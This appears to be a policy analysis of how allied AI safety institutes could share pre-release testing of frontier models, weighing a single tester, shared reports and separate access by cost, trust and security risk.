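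This exercise tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. No developer is known to have supplied an unreleased model. The members were again more interested in method than scores, so they did not rank the models by danger. The AI Security Institute (AISI) described the goal as common best practice for testing agents. Its list of participants does not include the United States, whose centre has more early access than any other except perhaps AISI.

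Released models suit these exercises because every institute can get the same version. The exercises are good practice for pre-release testing, but they use models that have already been released.

The Network has since begun to turn its lessons into guidance. At a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, members published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document on choosing and running automated tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents it as part of a continuing effort. Automated tests are the cheapest kind and the easiest for a small institute to copy. The guidance will help less with expert red-teaming, which depends on people who are hard to hire.

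### One tester, shared results or access for all

The simplest way for more allies to benefit from early testing is for one institute to test on behalf of the rest. AISI is the obvious candidate, with more than 100 technical staff and £80 million a year. Eight more institutes of that size would need 800 specialists and £640 million a year. Most allies could manage with much less, but even the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, according to The Next Web.

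Much of the saving would come from building each test only once. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, whereas 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on it cost about $2,000 in model use. If nine institutes each did the same 12 runs on a shared range, model use would cost about $18,000 in total, whereas building their own ranges would take a combined 45 months of team time. Sharing a range would also make the tasks more likely to leak into a model's training data, because more people would have them.

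If allies relied on AISI alone, they would also all lose their information whenever AISI lost access to models, as would have happened in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold models back from it. Britain's priorities would shape the tests too, which might leave out attacks in Korean or on German banks.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different single tester in July 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes it as a US-led organisation, funded by industry, that would evaluate frontier models before deployment. Developers would deal with one body instead of nine, but the allies would rely on the United States for the results, and the companies would pay for the testing of their own models.

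Sharing results but not models is the least demanding option. An ally would need only enough specialists to understand a report and pass warnings to the right people, and no additional laboratory would have to guard an unreleased model. The developer could remove trade secrets from the report first, as it can when AISI sends results to the Americans. But the recipients could not check the work, and a report that arrived after the launch would not give their hospitals and banks any time to prepare before it.

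They would also need to know what the developer had removed. The AI Office plans to hold a workshop in January 2027 on a different kind of test, "embedded evaluation", in which outside experts get access much like an employee's over a long period. One question in the European Commission's *Call for participants* is whether a report should indicate what has been redacted and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. A rule requiring both disclosures would make the results AISI shares much easier to trust.

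Separate access for each ally is the most expensive option, but duplicated work can catch flaws that a single team would miss. Suppose that each team has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw and that the teams work independently. Each additional team then halves the chance that they all miss it, so the second team adds 25 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, while the fifth adds only about three. Teams that use the same software and follow the same guidance will tend to miss the same flaws, so in practice the later teams would add even less.

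The risks, by contrast, grow with each institute added. If each institute had a 2% chance of a serious security lapse in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse among nine institutes would be about 17% (1 − 0.98^9). The 2% is illustrative, but AISI's accident in July 2026 showed that even an experienced institute can lose control of a test. The developer would also have to supervise nine sets of testers. OpenAI's staff met AISI's about once a week during their work on safeguards in 2025, so nine such arrangements would mean about nine meetings a week in the busiest period before a launch.

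Hungary has proposed going further than separate access by putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Lena considers access necessary but not enough, because the companies still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and need not disclose those decisions.

On these rough figures, two or three institutes with their own access and private tests would provide most of the benefit, provided they sent their results to the other allies before a model's release. A second institute in the EU or Asia would also make the system less dependent on Britain's relations with Washington, but it would not protect anyone from another export directive like June's.

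The developers would also have to agree, and they currently decide on each request separately. RUSI argues that common standards for access would help companies resist political pressure, because a government could no longer press them one at a time. Common standards would also help allies. Japan got Mythos after its finance minister met the US Treasury secretary, and ENISA got Mythos 5 after months of negotiation, but South Korea and Canada can't tell from either case whom to ask for the next model.
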